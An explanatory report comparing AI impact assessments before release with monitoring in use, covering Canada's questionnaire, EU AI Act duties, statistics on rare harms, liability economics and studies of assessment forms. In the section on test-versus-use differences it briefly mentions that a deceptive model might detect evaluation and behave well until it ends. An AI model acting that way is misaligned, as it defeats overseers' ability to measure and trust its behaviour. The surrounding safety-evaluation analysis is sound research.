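# AI impact assessments before deployment and monitoring in use: which finds more of the harms

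## What the two methods are and how their completeness can be compared

An AI impact assessment is a study of how an AI system may affect people and society. An organisation records its answers to a set list of questions about the system, usually before anyone relies on it. Ongoing monitoring means collecting and reviewing evidence about a system while it is in use, such as logs, outcome data, complaints and incident reports. Canada's federal government and the European Union include both in their rules.

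Assessors reason from a description of a system that few people have used yet. Monitoring staff can examine real events, but only those that somebody logged or reported, and usually after someone has been harmed. How many of a system's harms each method finds, and how many of those anyone then repairs, are empirical questions that require fixed definitions.

A harm is a bad effect that an AI system contributes to, such as a wrongly refused benefit or a leaked medical record. It can affect people, groups, organisations or society. An incident is a recorded event in which an AI system contributed to harm. Many harms never become incidents because nobody records them. A mitigation is a change that prevents an identified harm or makes it rarer or less severe. The provider is the organisation that develops and supplies a system, and the deployer is the organisation that puts it to use. One company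 can be both. Pre-deployment assessment is any structured attempt to identify harms before people use a system, including laboratory tests and questionnaires.

### An impact assessment, step by step

Risk managers in many industries follow roughly the same sequence, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) divides into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. An impact assessment takes an organisation through these stages on paper. The assessors describe the system, list the people it will affect and the harms they could suffer, rate how likely and how severe each harm is, and choose mitigations, after which a responsible official signs the assessment.

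Canada requires federal departments that automate administrative decisions to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire whose format has roots in environmental assessment. It has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, according to the government's official guide, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a privacy research group, reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs completed one for a system that supports decisions on disability benefits.

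Forty-five of the 65 risk questions are descriptive, covering the project, the system, the algorithm, the decision and the data. Some of the project questions concern the people affected, for instance whether the system serves disadvantaged groups or has effects on persons with disabilities. The other 20 concern impact. In these, the department considers possible harms to rights and freedoms, equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy, health, economic interests and the environment. It also records how long the effects of a decision would last and whether they would be reversible.

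The rating step gives a project up to 169 risk points, including 55 for data and 52 for impact. The percentage of the maximum places the project at one of four levels, from Level I (little or no impact) to Level IV (very high impact). The mitigation questions carry a further 77 points, for consultation, data quality, privacy protection and procedural fairness, which includes audit trails and a way to challenge decisions. Earning at least 80% of those 77 points reduces the risk score by 15%, while earning less does not reduce it at all. For example, a project with 90 risk points, or 53% of the maximum, is at Level III. With 62 mitigation points, its score falls to 76.5, or 45%, which puts it at Level II, but with 61 it stays at Level III. The level determines the safeguards that the department must adopt, such as the type of peer review and the extent of human involvement in decisions.

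Departments must consult their lawyers from the concept stage and publish the final result in both official languages. They complete the form at the start of design and again before the system goes into production, so that the published version matches what they built. They then review it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The Government of Canada acknowledges in the same guidance that developers will find it difficult to anticipate every risk while still building the system.

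Nearly a third of the available points concern data, and two projects with equal scores can threaten different people in different ways, so the score is not a count of harms. The World Privacy Forum warned that errors in such scores and misreadings of them can create further risks, especially where users lack documentation and guidance. The scoring of unknown answers matters more for completeness. A department that does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score, so a team that never checked how its system performs for claimants with disabilities can end up with a lower risk score than a team that checked and found a problem. Unintended uses are another weakness, and not only in Canada. Most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, according to Ziosi and colleagues.

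### Testing the system before release

In a pre-deployment evaluation, testers run the system on test inputs and measure what it does. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes exploratory evaluation, which is open-ended probing, from directed evaluation, which follows fixed steps. The testers select a target, such as a particular risk of harm. They turn it into something observable, measure that, and judge the result against a standard of what is good, fair or safe enough.

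For a chatbot that advises people on welfare benefits, the target might be wrong advice about eligibility, and the metric might be the share of 500 test questions it answers incorrectly. If it gets 20 wrong, the error rate is 4%. The test does not determine whether 4% is acceptable or who will lose money because of the wrong answers.

A questionnaire cannot provide that error rate, but a directed test can only check for a harm that somebody has already thought of. Such tests mostly confirm, quantify or dismiss harms already on a list, and testers who want to lengthen the list have to probe more freely.

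Context is the other limit. Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed evaluating AI at three layers: capability, human interaction and systemic impact. They used misinformation as an example. Capability tests measure how often a model produces false statements. Whether people believe those statements depends on who is using the product and how clearly it marks synthetic content, so researchers also have to study how people interact with it. Effects on public trust in the media depend on social norms and on institutions such as fact-checkers. The group called capability evaluation, then the main approach to safety testing, critical but insufficient. Developers can run capability tests in a laboratory, but effects on whole societies can mostly be studied only in real use, when evaluation begins to overlap with monitoring.

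### What monitoring collects

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) sorts the evidence from systems in use into three kinds. Model integration and usage data show which companies build a model into their products, which industries adopt it and how heavily they use it. The US Census Bureau's survey of AI use in businesses is an example. Application usage data, such as logs, user feedback and field tests, show what people do with a particular product. Impact and incident data cover the consequences of use, and include incident and near-miss reports, surveys of affected people and indicators such as employment rates.

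Analysts learn most from these data by combining them. If a few systems screen job applications for many employers, one biased system could shut the same applicants out of many workplaces at once. Usage data would reveal the concentration, but an analyst would need data on applicants' outcomes or complaints to detect the bias.

Usage data also supply the denominator for prevalence, which is how often a behaviour or harm occurs per unit of use. A count of ten complaints does not show whether they came from 1,000 conversations, a rate of 1,000 per 100,000, or from ten million, a rate of 0.1 per 100,000.

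No single organisation holds all three kinds of data. The company that hosts a model knows how much traffic it handles, the company that built the application has the users' conversations, and the people harmed may have no contact with either. Privacy and commercial secrecy restrict what these parties share. When people run a freely downloadable model on their own hardware, hardly anyone can collect usage data at scale. A count of harms found by monitoring therefore means little unless the reader knows who was monitoring and what they could see.

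Stein and colleagues assume that information from before release cannot fully predict a system's effects, because these arise from interactions with people, institutions and other tools. That is a good reason to monitor, but it does not establish how much the earlier information fails to predict.

### What EU law requires before and after release

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies both methods to high-risk systems. These are AI systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, and AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

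Before release, providers' main duty is risk management under Article 9. They must identify and analyse "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights, as quoted in *Article 9 Risk Management System*, a reprint of the text by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The article describes a continuous process over the system's whole life, but providers must have it in place before the system goes on the market, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A harm that no reasonable provider could have foreseen falls outside this part of the duty, although it would still count against the completeness of the risk assessment.

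Some deployers must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. The European Commission's *Article 27* page names public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of certain systems in Annex III, which are those for credit scoring and for life and health insurance. The assessment has six elements:

- the deployer's processes in which it will use the system
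- the period and frequency of use
- the categories of people likely to feel the effects
- the specific risks of harm to those people
- the arrangements for human oversight
- the measures to take if the risks materialise, including complaint procedures

Unlike the Canadian form, the list includes no score. The deployer must notify the authorities of the results and update any element that goes out of date.

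After release, Article 72, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72 Post-Market Monitoring by Providers and Post-Market Monitoring Plan*, requires providers to actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. Article 73 also requires them to report serious incidents to the authorities within set deadlines. The European Commission's *Recital 155* page gives the legislators' reasons: providers should learn from experience of use and correct faults in good time, and some systems go on learning after release.

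As of December 2026, the pre-deployment duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the part of the Act that contains Articles 9 and 27 until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Legislators cited late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The regulation also lets deployers reuse parts of an existing data protection assessment in their fundamental rights assessment.

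It is less clear when the monitoring duties apply. Articles 72 and 73 belong to a different chapter, which the legislators did not postpone. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology law, therefore records both articles as applicable since 2 August 2026 to providers of AI in many Annex I products (*Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus*). But the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the 2027 and 2028 dates for the high-risk rules without singling out monitoring, and does not list monitoring among the duties that authorities began to enforce in August 2026.

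Legislators also postponed the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. Under the amended Article 111, the Act will cover high-risk systems marketed before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards, with a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. Article 72 may therefore formally apply before the later dates but cover hardly any systems. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, including a template, is not due until 2 September 2027.

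### Completeness as a share of known harms

Completeness is the share of the harms in a stated reference set that a method identified. The reference set is a compiled list of the system's harms. Nobody ever has the full list, so every completeness figure is relative to the reference set used.

In an invented example, reviewers have confirmed 40 distinct harms a year after a benefits agency introduced its chatbot. The assessors had named 24 of them before release, and the monitoring team found 22. Both teams identified 12 of the same harms, so together they identified 24 + 22 − 12 = 34. Journalists and claimants' groups found the other 6.

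The assessment found 24 of the 40 harms, a completeness of 60%, and the monitoring found 22, or 55%. Together they found 34, or 85%. An agency that dropped its monitoring because the assessment found slightly more would have missed 10 harms that the assessors did not anticipate.

In these shares, a confusing menu counts as much as a wrongly stopped pension. Suppose instead that 8 of the 40 harms are severe and count five points each, while the 32 minor ones count one point each.

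| Who identified the harms | Harms | Severe | Minor | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors only | 12 | 1 | 11 | 16 |
| Monitoring team only | 10 | 4 | 6 | 26 |
| Both | 12 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Outsiders only | 6 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 40 | 8 | 32 | 72 |

The assessors now have 36 of 72 points, or 50%, and the monitoring team has 46, or 64%, so the order has reversed. A weight smaller than five would also reverse it. The assessors named 3 severe and 21 minor harms, and the monitoring team named 6 severe and 16 minor ones. If a severe harm counts *w* times as much as a minor one, the two methods tie when 3*w* + 21 = 6*w* + 16, or *w* = 5/3. Monitoring therefore ranks first in this example for anyone who thinks a severe harm is at least twice as bad as a minor one.

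Mitigation needs its own figure, because the method that identifies more harms can still lead to fewer being mitigated. If the agency mitigated 10 of the harms its assessors had named and 14 of those its monitoring team found, the shares are 25% and 35% of the 40 harms.

Completeness also doesn't account for false alarms. An assessor who lists 400 conceivable harms will probably cover most of the 40 real ones, but the designers won't know where to start. The result depends, too, on how reviewers count harms. "Wrong advice" can be one harm or five, depending on whether they split it by topic, such as pensions and housing.

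### Why real comparisons are difficult

The list of confirmed harms may be incomplete. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping, and their method can be used here. Of the 22 harms that the monitoring team found, the assessors had named 12, or about 55%. If the assessors did equally well on all harms, the 24 they named are also about 55% of the total. The total would then be 24 × 22 / 12 = 44, which is 4 more than the 40 that anyone has confirmed. This estimate assumes that the two lists are independent, which they seldom are. Conspicuous harms tend to appear on both lists, which makes the estimate too low. If each method suits a different sort of harm, the lists overlap less and the estimate is too high.

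The origin of a reference set can also decide the result in advance. Existing public databases of AI incidents draw on public channels, as Stein and colleagues note, and so they favour harms that somebody noticed and publicised. Using such a list as the reference gives monitoring an advantage, whereas a list that experts drew up in a workshop would give assessors one.

Prevented harms distort the comparison in a subtler way. Suppose that the agency's assessors had named 6 further harms and the designers had removed the causes before release. None of the 6 occurred, so they appear in no complaint, log or news story and are not among the 40. If the reviewers add them to the reference set, the assessment's share rises to 30/46, or 65%, and monitoring's falls to 22/46, or 48%. The more harms an organisation prevents by acting on its assessment, the fewer of the assessment's findings appear in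 a set of observed events. But the reviewers cannot credit the assessment with every predicted harm that did not occur, because some would never have happened anyway, and a harm's absence alone does not show whether the designers prevented it.

An assessment's measured completeness can also fall over time, because its list of harms is fixed on a certain date while monitoring continues for years. If the monitoring team finds 10 new harms in the second year and nobody else finds any, its completeness rises from 55% to 32/50, or 64%. The assessment's completeness drops from 60% to 24/50, or 48%, although the assessors' work has not changed. The comparison is harder still when organisations update their assessments. In Canada, departments can use monitoring results to inform their scheduled reviews, so a later version of the form may contain harms that were only discovered in use.

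A direct test would therefore need one system and two separate lists of harms. The researchers would freeze the assessors' list on the day of release and keep it from the monitoring team, who might otherwise search for what is already on it. They would fix the monitoring period in advance and record every harm the designers removed before launch. A third group, with its own sources, would then merge the lists and remove false alarms. Researchers who can't do all of this can still measure one method against a partial reference set, such as a year of incident reports, provided they state which harms that set is likely to leave out.

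## Theory: which harms each method can and cannot detect

Some differences between the two lists would be predictable before such a study. Testers choose a limited number of uses and try them for a limited time. Monitoring covers far more uses, but only those that somebody records.

### Rare harms and the number of tests

Suppose a harm occurs in a fraction *p* of uses, and testers try *n* uses drawn at random from those people will make of the system. Each trial has probability 1 − *p* of not producing the harm. If the trials are independent, the probability that none produces it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of seeing the harm at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

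If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in 1 of every 10 million conversations, a test of 1 million conversations has only about a 9.5% chance of producing an example. The testers would need about 30 million conversations to raise that chance to 95%. After release, a chatbot with 10 million conversations a day would produce about one case daily.

A clean test result therefore supports only a weak conclusion. If *n* trials produce no cases, the 95% upper bound on the rate is the *p* that solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. For small *p*, ln (1 − *p*)^*n* is close to −*np*, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so the bound is about 3/*n*. A million conversations without a case rule out only rates above roughly 3 per million, which is thirty times the true rate in the example. A benefits agency that asks its chatbot 500 questions and gets no wrong answers can rule out only error rates above 0.6%.

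Testers do not have to sample at random, though. Suppose the dangerous advice arises only when people ask about combining two particular medicines, that 1 conversation in 100,000 is about this combination, and that 1% of those conversations produce it. The overall rate is still 1 in 10 million, yet 300 test conversations about the combination have a 95% chance of exposing the fault. A rare fault is therefore hard to find in an assessment only when testers don't know which conversations to try.

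### Differences between the test and real use

A larger sample does not help if it leaves out the people or situations that the system handles badly. If the chatbot fails for claimants who write in a dialect that the test set lacks, the testers will miss that failure however many questions they ask.

Even when the test set includes such a group, an average can hide its results. Suppose 20 of 1,000 test conversations come from claimants whose disability affects their writing, and the chatbot fails in 4 of those and in 10 of the other 980. The overall failure rate is 1.4%, but the group's rate is 20%. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, call this distributional concealment. They reviewed 28 documented deployments in fields such as education, healthcare and law. One of their examples is a tenant-screening score that obscured disparities by race and by use of housing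 vouchers. They chose the cases to illustrate types of failure, so their review can't be used to estimate how common each type is.

Other harms arise only in conditions that a test lacks. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a study of how developers should respond when a released model proves dangerous, lists bad interactions with other systems or organisations, unexpected misuse, and attacks on systems connected to critical infrastructure. It adds that a deceptive model might infer that it is being evaluated and behave well until the evaluation ends. Better test inputs would solve that problem only if the model mistook them for real use.

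People also change how they use a system after its release. O'Brien and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which a company, after a long period of safe use, raises the number of prompts that customers may send per hour. Hobbyists had been building autonomous agents on the model, but the old limit stopped the agents a few minutes into each hour. Under the new limit the agents work, startups sell them to ordinary customers, and an opposition group uses them to destabilise a small country's government. The original assessment could have been correct about the product as released. New tools, new prompting techniques, or a series of small updates that the developer never assesses can also make an assessment out of date.

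Adaptation can be as ordinary as checking less often. Caseworkers who check every answer from a chatbot in the first week may check hardly any by the third month, and a two-week trial would record only the careful behaviour. Mondal and Bhardwaj describe a related mistake, "temporal collapse", in which evaluators measure how well people perform with a system's help at one moment and treat the result as lasting ability. This measurement misses any decline in what people can do without help, such as the loss of skill among software developers.

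Some harms build up over months. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of chatbots and psychological harm, points out that one affectionate or flattering reply may be harmless while repeated or escalating ones may not be, depending on the user. Testers cannot make up for a short trial by recruiting more people, because a thousand volunteers who each use a chatbot for one day provide no information about anyone's ninetieth day. The simulated conversations that the Microsoft team generated to train its detectors had at most six turns.

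The remaining harms are those that nobody imagined. In testimony to Canadian MPs, reproduced on openparliament.ca, Christian Sandvig, a scholar of algorithmic systems, divided the harms of algorithms into foreseeable and unforeseeable ones and feared that the second group was "quite large". Sandvig said that many scandals, though not all, had involved results that no one would have wanted. Sandvig thought an assessment might have made some of the developers think more carefully, but found it hard to imagine anyone foreseeing other results. Sandvig gave no count, and teams may disagree about which scandals were foreseeable.

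### Estimating what two assessors both missed

An organisation can roughly estimate how many harms its assessors missed by having two of them list harms separately and then applying capture-recapture, the method ecologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose one assessor lists 20 harms, the other lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists. Together they have listed 25 different harms. The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30, so about 5 harms are on neither list.

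Two assessors with the same training are seldom as independent as the method requires, because they overlook the same things. Suppose the system has 10 further harms that neither assessor could have recognised, perhaps because both are engineers and the harms concern benefits law. The true total is then 40, but the two lists are unchanged, so the estimate is still 30.

Even partial blind spots can distort the result. For example, suppose there are 100 harms, half of them obvious and half obscure, and two assessors who each independently have a 90% chance of naming any obvious harm and a 10% chance of naming any obscure one. On average, each will list 50 harms, with 41 appearing on both lists, so together they will find 59. The estimated total is 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61, so the organisation would conclude that it had missed about 2 harms when it had missed 41.

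More generally, let *a* be the chance that an assessor names a particular harm, and suppose it is the same for both assessors. The estimate then tends towards the true total multiplied by (mean of *a*)² / (mean of *a*²). This ratio is below one whenever some harms are harder to spot than others. Here it is 0.25 / 0.41, or 0.61.

The estimate can also be too high. If the assessors word two of their shared harms so differently that a reviewer counts only 8 matches, the estimate rises from 30 to 37.5. When the assessors are similar and the matching is careful, the estimate is best read as a minimum.

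### What monitoring misses

Monitoring covers many more interactions than testing does, but this helps only if evidence of harm reaches the people monitoring. It often does not when the victim is not a user. If a landlord has a chatbot draft an unlawful eviction notice, the landlord will appear satisfied in the log, and the tenant may never learn that a chatbot was involved. In the invented case of the destabilised government, the company learns of the harm from investigative journalists, so it depends on the same selective publicity as the public incident databases.

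Harm to users often occurs after the conversation ends. If the chatbot wrongly tells a claimant that she does not qualify for a benefit, she may thank it and never apply. She will not complain, because she believes the answer. The agency could discover the error only by checking the advice against the rules or by following up with people who did not apply.

Akpinar and colleagues faced this problem with psychological harm, which depends on a user's circumstances and does not appear in the usage data that a provider collects. Instead of trying to detect the harm itself, they built detectors for eight kinds of chatbot behaviour that could lead to it, such as claiming to have emotions or presenting itself as better than human relationships. On responses labelled by a human annotator, the best detector found an average of 76% of the instances across the eight behaviours, and an average of 86%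 of its alarms were correct. The team had selected a sample rich in such behaviour, so the share of correct alarms would probably be lower in ordinary traffic. Even a perfect detector of these behaviours would not count the people who became dependent or isolated.

False alarms make rare harms especially hard to find. If a detector wrongly flags 1 in every 1,000 harmless conversations, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms in 10 million conversations, with perhaps one real case of the dangerous medical advice among them. A stricter detector would give reviewers less to check but could miss that case.

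Slow harms are hard to detect for a different reason. Incident reporting relies on an event, such as a crash, a leak or a wrongful arrest, that prompts somebody to file a report. A gradual loss of skill among caseworkers or a slow fall in the number of people who apply for a benefit involves no such event. To notice the trend, staff would have to choose an indicator in advance and measure it for long enough. Somebody must therefore already suspect the harm, so monitoring can miss some of the same harms that assessors fail to foresee.

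Even a clear trend does not establish a cause. If applications fall by 8% in the year after the chatbot arrives, the reason might be the chatbot, a stronger job market or a change in the rules. Statisticians define the effect of a treatment on person *i* as *Y*ᵢ(1) − *Y*ᵢ(0), the difference between the person's outcome with the treatment and without it. *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems* (Ganguly, Fazlija and colleagues, 2023) explains that only one of these outcomes occurs for any individual. Researchers therefore estimate an average effect, ideally by assigning people to the treatment at random and comparing them with the rest. An agency cannot make this comparison if it gives everyone the chatbot on the same day.

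A comparison group may also need to be very large. Suppose that 1% of claimants wrongly lose a benefit each year without the chatbot and 1.1% with it. The agency would need about 160,000 claimants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level. Each extra error also looks like an ordinary administrative mistake, so an unfamiliar harm to ten people may be easier to notice than a thousand extra cases of a familiar one.

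Even a random split can fail to measure effects on whole societies. The method Ganguly and colleagues describe assumes that treating one person does not alter another's outcome. If half of all job applicants use AI to write their applications, the other half face different competition, so their outcomes no longer show what would happen without the tool.

Finally, monitoring detects harm only after it has happened. If each case has a chance *d* of being reported to the provider, the first report comes, on average, with case number 1/*d*. If one case in twenty is reported, an average of 20 people will have been harmed by the first report, and 60 by the third if the provider waits for three reports before investigating. An agency can later repay a benefit it wrongly stopped, but it cannot undo a death or recall a leaked medical record, and even one case of a catastrophic harm is unacceptable.

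### Safety rules before the event and liability after it

Economists have studied a closely related choice that governments face between controlling a dangerous activity with safety rules in advance and letting victims sue afterwards. Liability differs from monitoring but depends on similar evidence, because victims cannot sue over a harm they have not noticed or traced.

The standard analysis is Steven Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). In this model, a firm spends an amount *x* on care, and the probability of an accident, *p*(*x*), falls as it spends more. An accident does harm *h*, which differs between firms. The best level of care for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm.

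Under liability, each firm knows its own *h* and chooses care to suit its own costs. But it pays for harm only if somebody sues, which happens with probability *q*, and it cannot pay more than its assets, *y*. It therefore minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*), and takes too little care whenever *q* is below one or *y* is below *h*. Regulation avoids this problem because firms must meet the standard whether or not anyone would sue. But the regulator knows only how *h* varies across firms, and must set one standard for all of them. The best single standard suits a firm of average risk, so it is too strict for safer firms and too lax for more dangerous ones.

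An invented example compares the two errors. Suppose the accident probability is 1/(1 + *x*), with money in thousands of dollars. An accident causes harm of 4 at a low-risk firm and 196 at a high-risk one. Both firms can afford to pay, but victims sue in only one case in four.

| Arrangement | Care by low-risk firm | Care by high-risk firm | Total cost of care and expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
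| Ideal care | 1 | 13 | 30 |
| One rule for both | 9 | 9 | 38 |
| Liability only | 0 | 6 | 38 |
| Liability and a rule requiring 1 | 1 | 6 | 37 |

With these numbers, the rule and liability do equally badly, and a slightly higher chance of a lawsuit would make liability the better choice. Combining them costs less than using either alone. The rule can also be much more lenient when combined with liability, because the threat of lawsuits keeps the high-risk firm well above the minimum. Shavell proves that a combination is generally best, except at the extremes. If firms always pay in full, liability alone is enough, and if the threat of lawsuits is too weak, adding liability to regulation changes nothing.

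Shavell (1983) adds administrative cost to the comparison in a companion paper, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, which appeared in a law journal in 1984. He concludes that liability is suitable for ordinary accidents, while serious hazards to health or the environment call for direct rules.

According to Shavell, victims might not sue if a harm is hard to trace to its source or is spread thinly over many people. These harms are also hard to detect through monitoring, so the economic case for action before release is strongest where evidence from use is likely to be poorest. But the model assumes that the regulator and the firms together know the whole risk, even in an extension where the regulator knows something about the danger that the firms do not. It therefore leaves out harms that nobody has imagined, and an argument for rules in advance does not show that assessors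 could write the right ones.

Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, object that Shavell's case for combining liability with regulation depends on bankruptcy or on victims who never sue. If neither occurs, safety rules are unnecessary in his basic model. They show that uncertainty about the law is enough to create a need for rules. Under a negligence standard, a firm pays only if a court later decides that it took too little care, and the firm has to guess how much care the court will require. Extra care reduces both the expected damage and the chance of losing in court. Depending on which effects dominate, a firm may take too little or too much care, and a safety rule can correct some of the resulting inefficiency.

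Kolstad and colleagues give genetic engineering as an example of great legal uncertainty, because neither scientists nor courts have much experience with such a new technology. Newer uses of AI are in a similar position. Kolstad and colleagues agree with Shavell that a rule should usually demand less when it works alongside liability than when it works alone. A later article, *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation*, extends the case for using both to deaths and serious injuries, for which no payment fully compensates the victim.

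### Collingridge's dilemma of control

Shavell compared two ways of controlling a known type of risk, whereas David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, examined how knowledge and control change as a technology spreads. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he wrote that people can control a technology early on but do not yet know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

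The essay *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains why technologies are hard to control both early and late. Early technologies are still changing, and their effects become evident only as people deploy them, scale them up and build them into social and economic life. By then people and institutions have adjusted to the technology, and groups with an interest in keeping it obstruct effective control. For a single AI system, this dilemma would mean that assessors have the most freedom to change the design but the least evidence about its effects, while monitoring staff have that evidence after other organisations have come to depend on the product.

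Genus and Stirling reply that writers who cite the dilemma tend to neglect what Collingridge proposed to do about it. He recommended decisions that people can correct later and technologies that still perform reasonably well when people make mistakes. He also wanted society to keep several technical options open so that it would not depend on one. Many small units are easier to change than a few huge ones. Even for a new technology, people have some early knowledge from similar decisions, which can help them avoid big mistakes.

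Software that a provider runs on its own servers is unusually easy to correct. O'Brien and colleagues write that the provider can block particular users, limit how often people can use a model, remove features, ban some applications or, at the extreme, shut the model down. Providers largely cannot enforce these measures on a model that people have downloaded and run themselves. Even on the provider's servers, a shutdown may be hard if hospitals or emergency services rely on the product. Providers therefore have to plan for corrections before release, for instance by keeping an older system ready as a replacement, which costs money even if nobody ever needs it.

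A staged release eases the dilemma further, because the provider can learn about harms while it still controls how widely the system is used. Suppose a harm occurs in 1 of every 100,000 conversations. A provider that first allows 300,000 conversations should expect about 3 cases and has a 95% chance of at least one. If it went straight to 100 million conversations, it should expect about 1,000 cases. If the provider chooses the first users at random, it can also compare them with people still waiting for access. The method only works if staff would recognise the harm and if the harm occurs before the trial ends, so a three-month trial would not reveal a harm that takes two years to develop.

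### Which method is better placed for each type of harm

The table applies these arguments to AI systems. It assumes competent assessors and a monitoring team with access to logs and complaints.

| Type of harm | Better placed | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent faults in a system's output | Assessment | A few hundred tests will usually expose them before anyone relies on the system. |
| Rare, with a known trigger | Assessment | Testers can concentrate on the trigger. |
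| Rare, with an unknown trigger | Monitoring | Real use supplies millions of trials, if staff can recognise a case. |
| Concentrated in a small group of users | Assessment if the assessors know of the group, otherwise monitoring | Either method must report the group's results separately from the average. |
| Due to unexpected uses, adaptation or other systems | Monitoring | The conditions for the harm may not exist before release. |
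| Gradual harm to users | Monitoring, with long-term follow-up | Short tests end too early, and ordinary logs omit most outcomes. |
| Harm to people who are not users | Assessment | Assessors can consider anyone, whereas logs mainly cover users. |
| A small rise in a common problem | Monitoring, with a comparison group | No single case reveals the cause. |
| Irreversible or catastrophic | Assessment | Monitoring may find the harm only after it has happened. |
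| Unimagined, with no visible event or record | Neither | Assessors do not look for it and monitoring staff have nothing to examine. |

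## Experiments on assessment forms and tools

Assessors miss some harms because nobody on the team thinks of them. A good form or software tool might help, and researchers have tested several since 2022. In most of these experiments, people use different kinds of help to consider the harms of an AI system, and the researchers compare their answers.

### Questions that name a harm or a group

Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, tested three real forms: Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a similar form from the US government's CIO Council, and Microsoft's Responsible AI Impact Assessment. Thirty-eight students on a university course about AI and society worked in teams of three or four during one 80-minute class. Each student played a machine learning scientist, a product manager or a representative of users. Half the teams assessed an imaginary video chatbot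 whose users could choose what kind of person it portrayed. The other teams assessed the same technology as a tool for first-round job interviews.

The students answered the same questions individually before and after their team worked on the form. Half changed their minds about which of seven values, such as fairness or safety, was most urgent for their product. Average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 out of 5, and average excitement fell from 4.11 to 3.94. Of the 19 students whose concern changed, 15 became more concerned.

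Students also listed the three issues they thought developers should address first. Five students added stereotyping after the exercise, and all five had used the Microsoft form, which has a question about it. Several who had used the US government form, the only one with a question about people under 18, added effects on children.

The questions on a form therefore influence which harms people consider. An organisation may be able to make every team think about children by adding one line. But the assessment then depends on a list that somebody wrote earlier, perhaps with other systems in mind. One student complained that nothing on the Canadian form had made the team think critically about accessibility. Canada has since added questions about accessibility, but teams that used the earlier version could easily have overlooked it.

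Some students raised broader concerns that nobody had listed beforehand, including job losses and other effects on people who would never use the product. More students also suggested mitigations, including audit trails, which the Canadian form covers in detail.

No students discussed the products without a form, so an hour of talking to classmates may explain part of the change. Discussion alone is less likely to explain why particular forms were linked to particular concerns, since every team could talk. Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests and treated their numbers as suggestive. The study can't show whether naming one harm makes people neglect others, because students could list only three issues and anyone who added stereotyping had to drop something else.

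In *AHA!*, Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023) varied the wording of questions more systematically. Their tool, also called AHA!, builds a table with the people a system affects in the rows and the system's possible faults in the columns. Each cell becomes a short scenario, such as one in which the system wrongly rejects a qualified job applicant. The scenario ends with the words "you may be harmed because", and paid online workers or a language model complete the sentence.

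When the sentence mentioned financial strain instead of harm in general, the answers about hiring and loans included more lost jobs, loans and other opportunities. For a system that detects toxic posts, scenarios about missed posts produced more examples of harm to how groups are portrayed, while those about false alarms produced more examples of people losing opportunities or resources. An assessor who asks only about false alarms could therefore miss some of the harm to how groups are portrayed. Describing an error as repeated or especially serious made no significant difference to the types of harm, though the change in wording was slight.

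Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, found that wording also affects what language models expose when they are used as testers.

### A specified use

In the classroom study, the chatbot with no fixed purpose was harder to assess. Students assessing it reported that parts of all three forms did not seem to apply. One pointed out that the problems would depend on which industry adopted the chatbot. Some teams had to guess how people would use it, and one student could not choose a single answer about the role of humans because several were possible.

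The stated use also changed what students wrote. Students with the interview tool were more likely to put fairness first, and some worried that candidates would cheat or recite keywords. Those with the general chatbot more often chose safety or human autonomy and mentioned deepfakes. Johnson and Heidari did not count the harms each group found, so students given a specific use may have found different harms but not more of them.

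In *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) built a template that divides a system's intended use into five parts: the purpose, the technical capability, the sector, the organisation or person in charge of the system, and the people affected. For a benefits chatbot, these might be answering questions about eligibility, generating text, social security, the benefits agency, and claimants. The team based the template on the EU's AI Act, a US government framework for managing AI risks, and an international standard. They revised it over five versions with 14 AI practitioners and 6 compliance experts.

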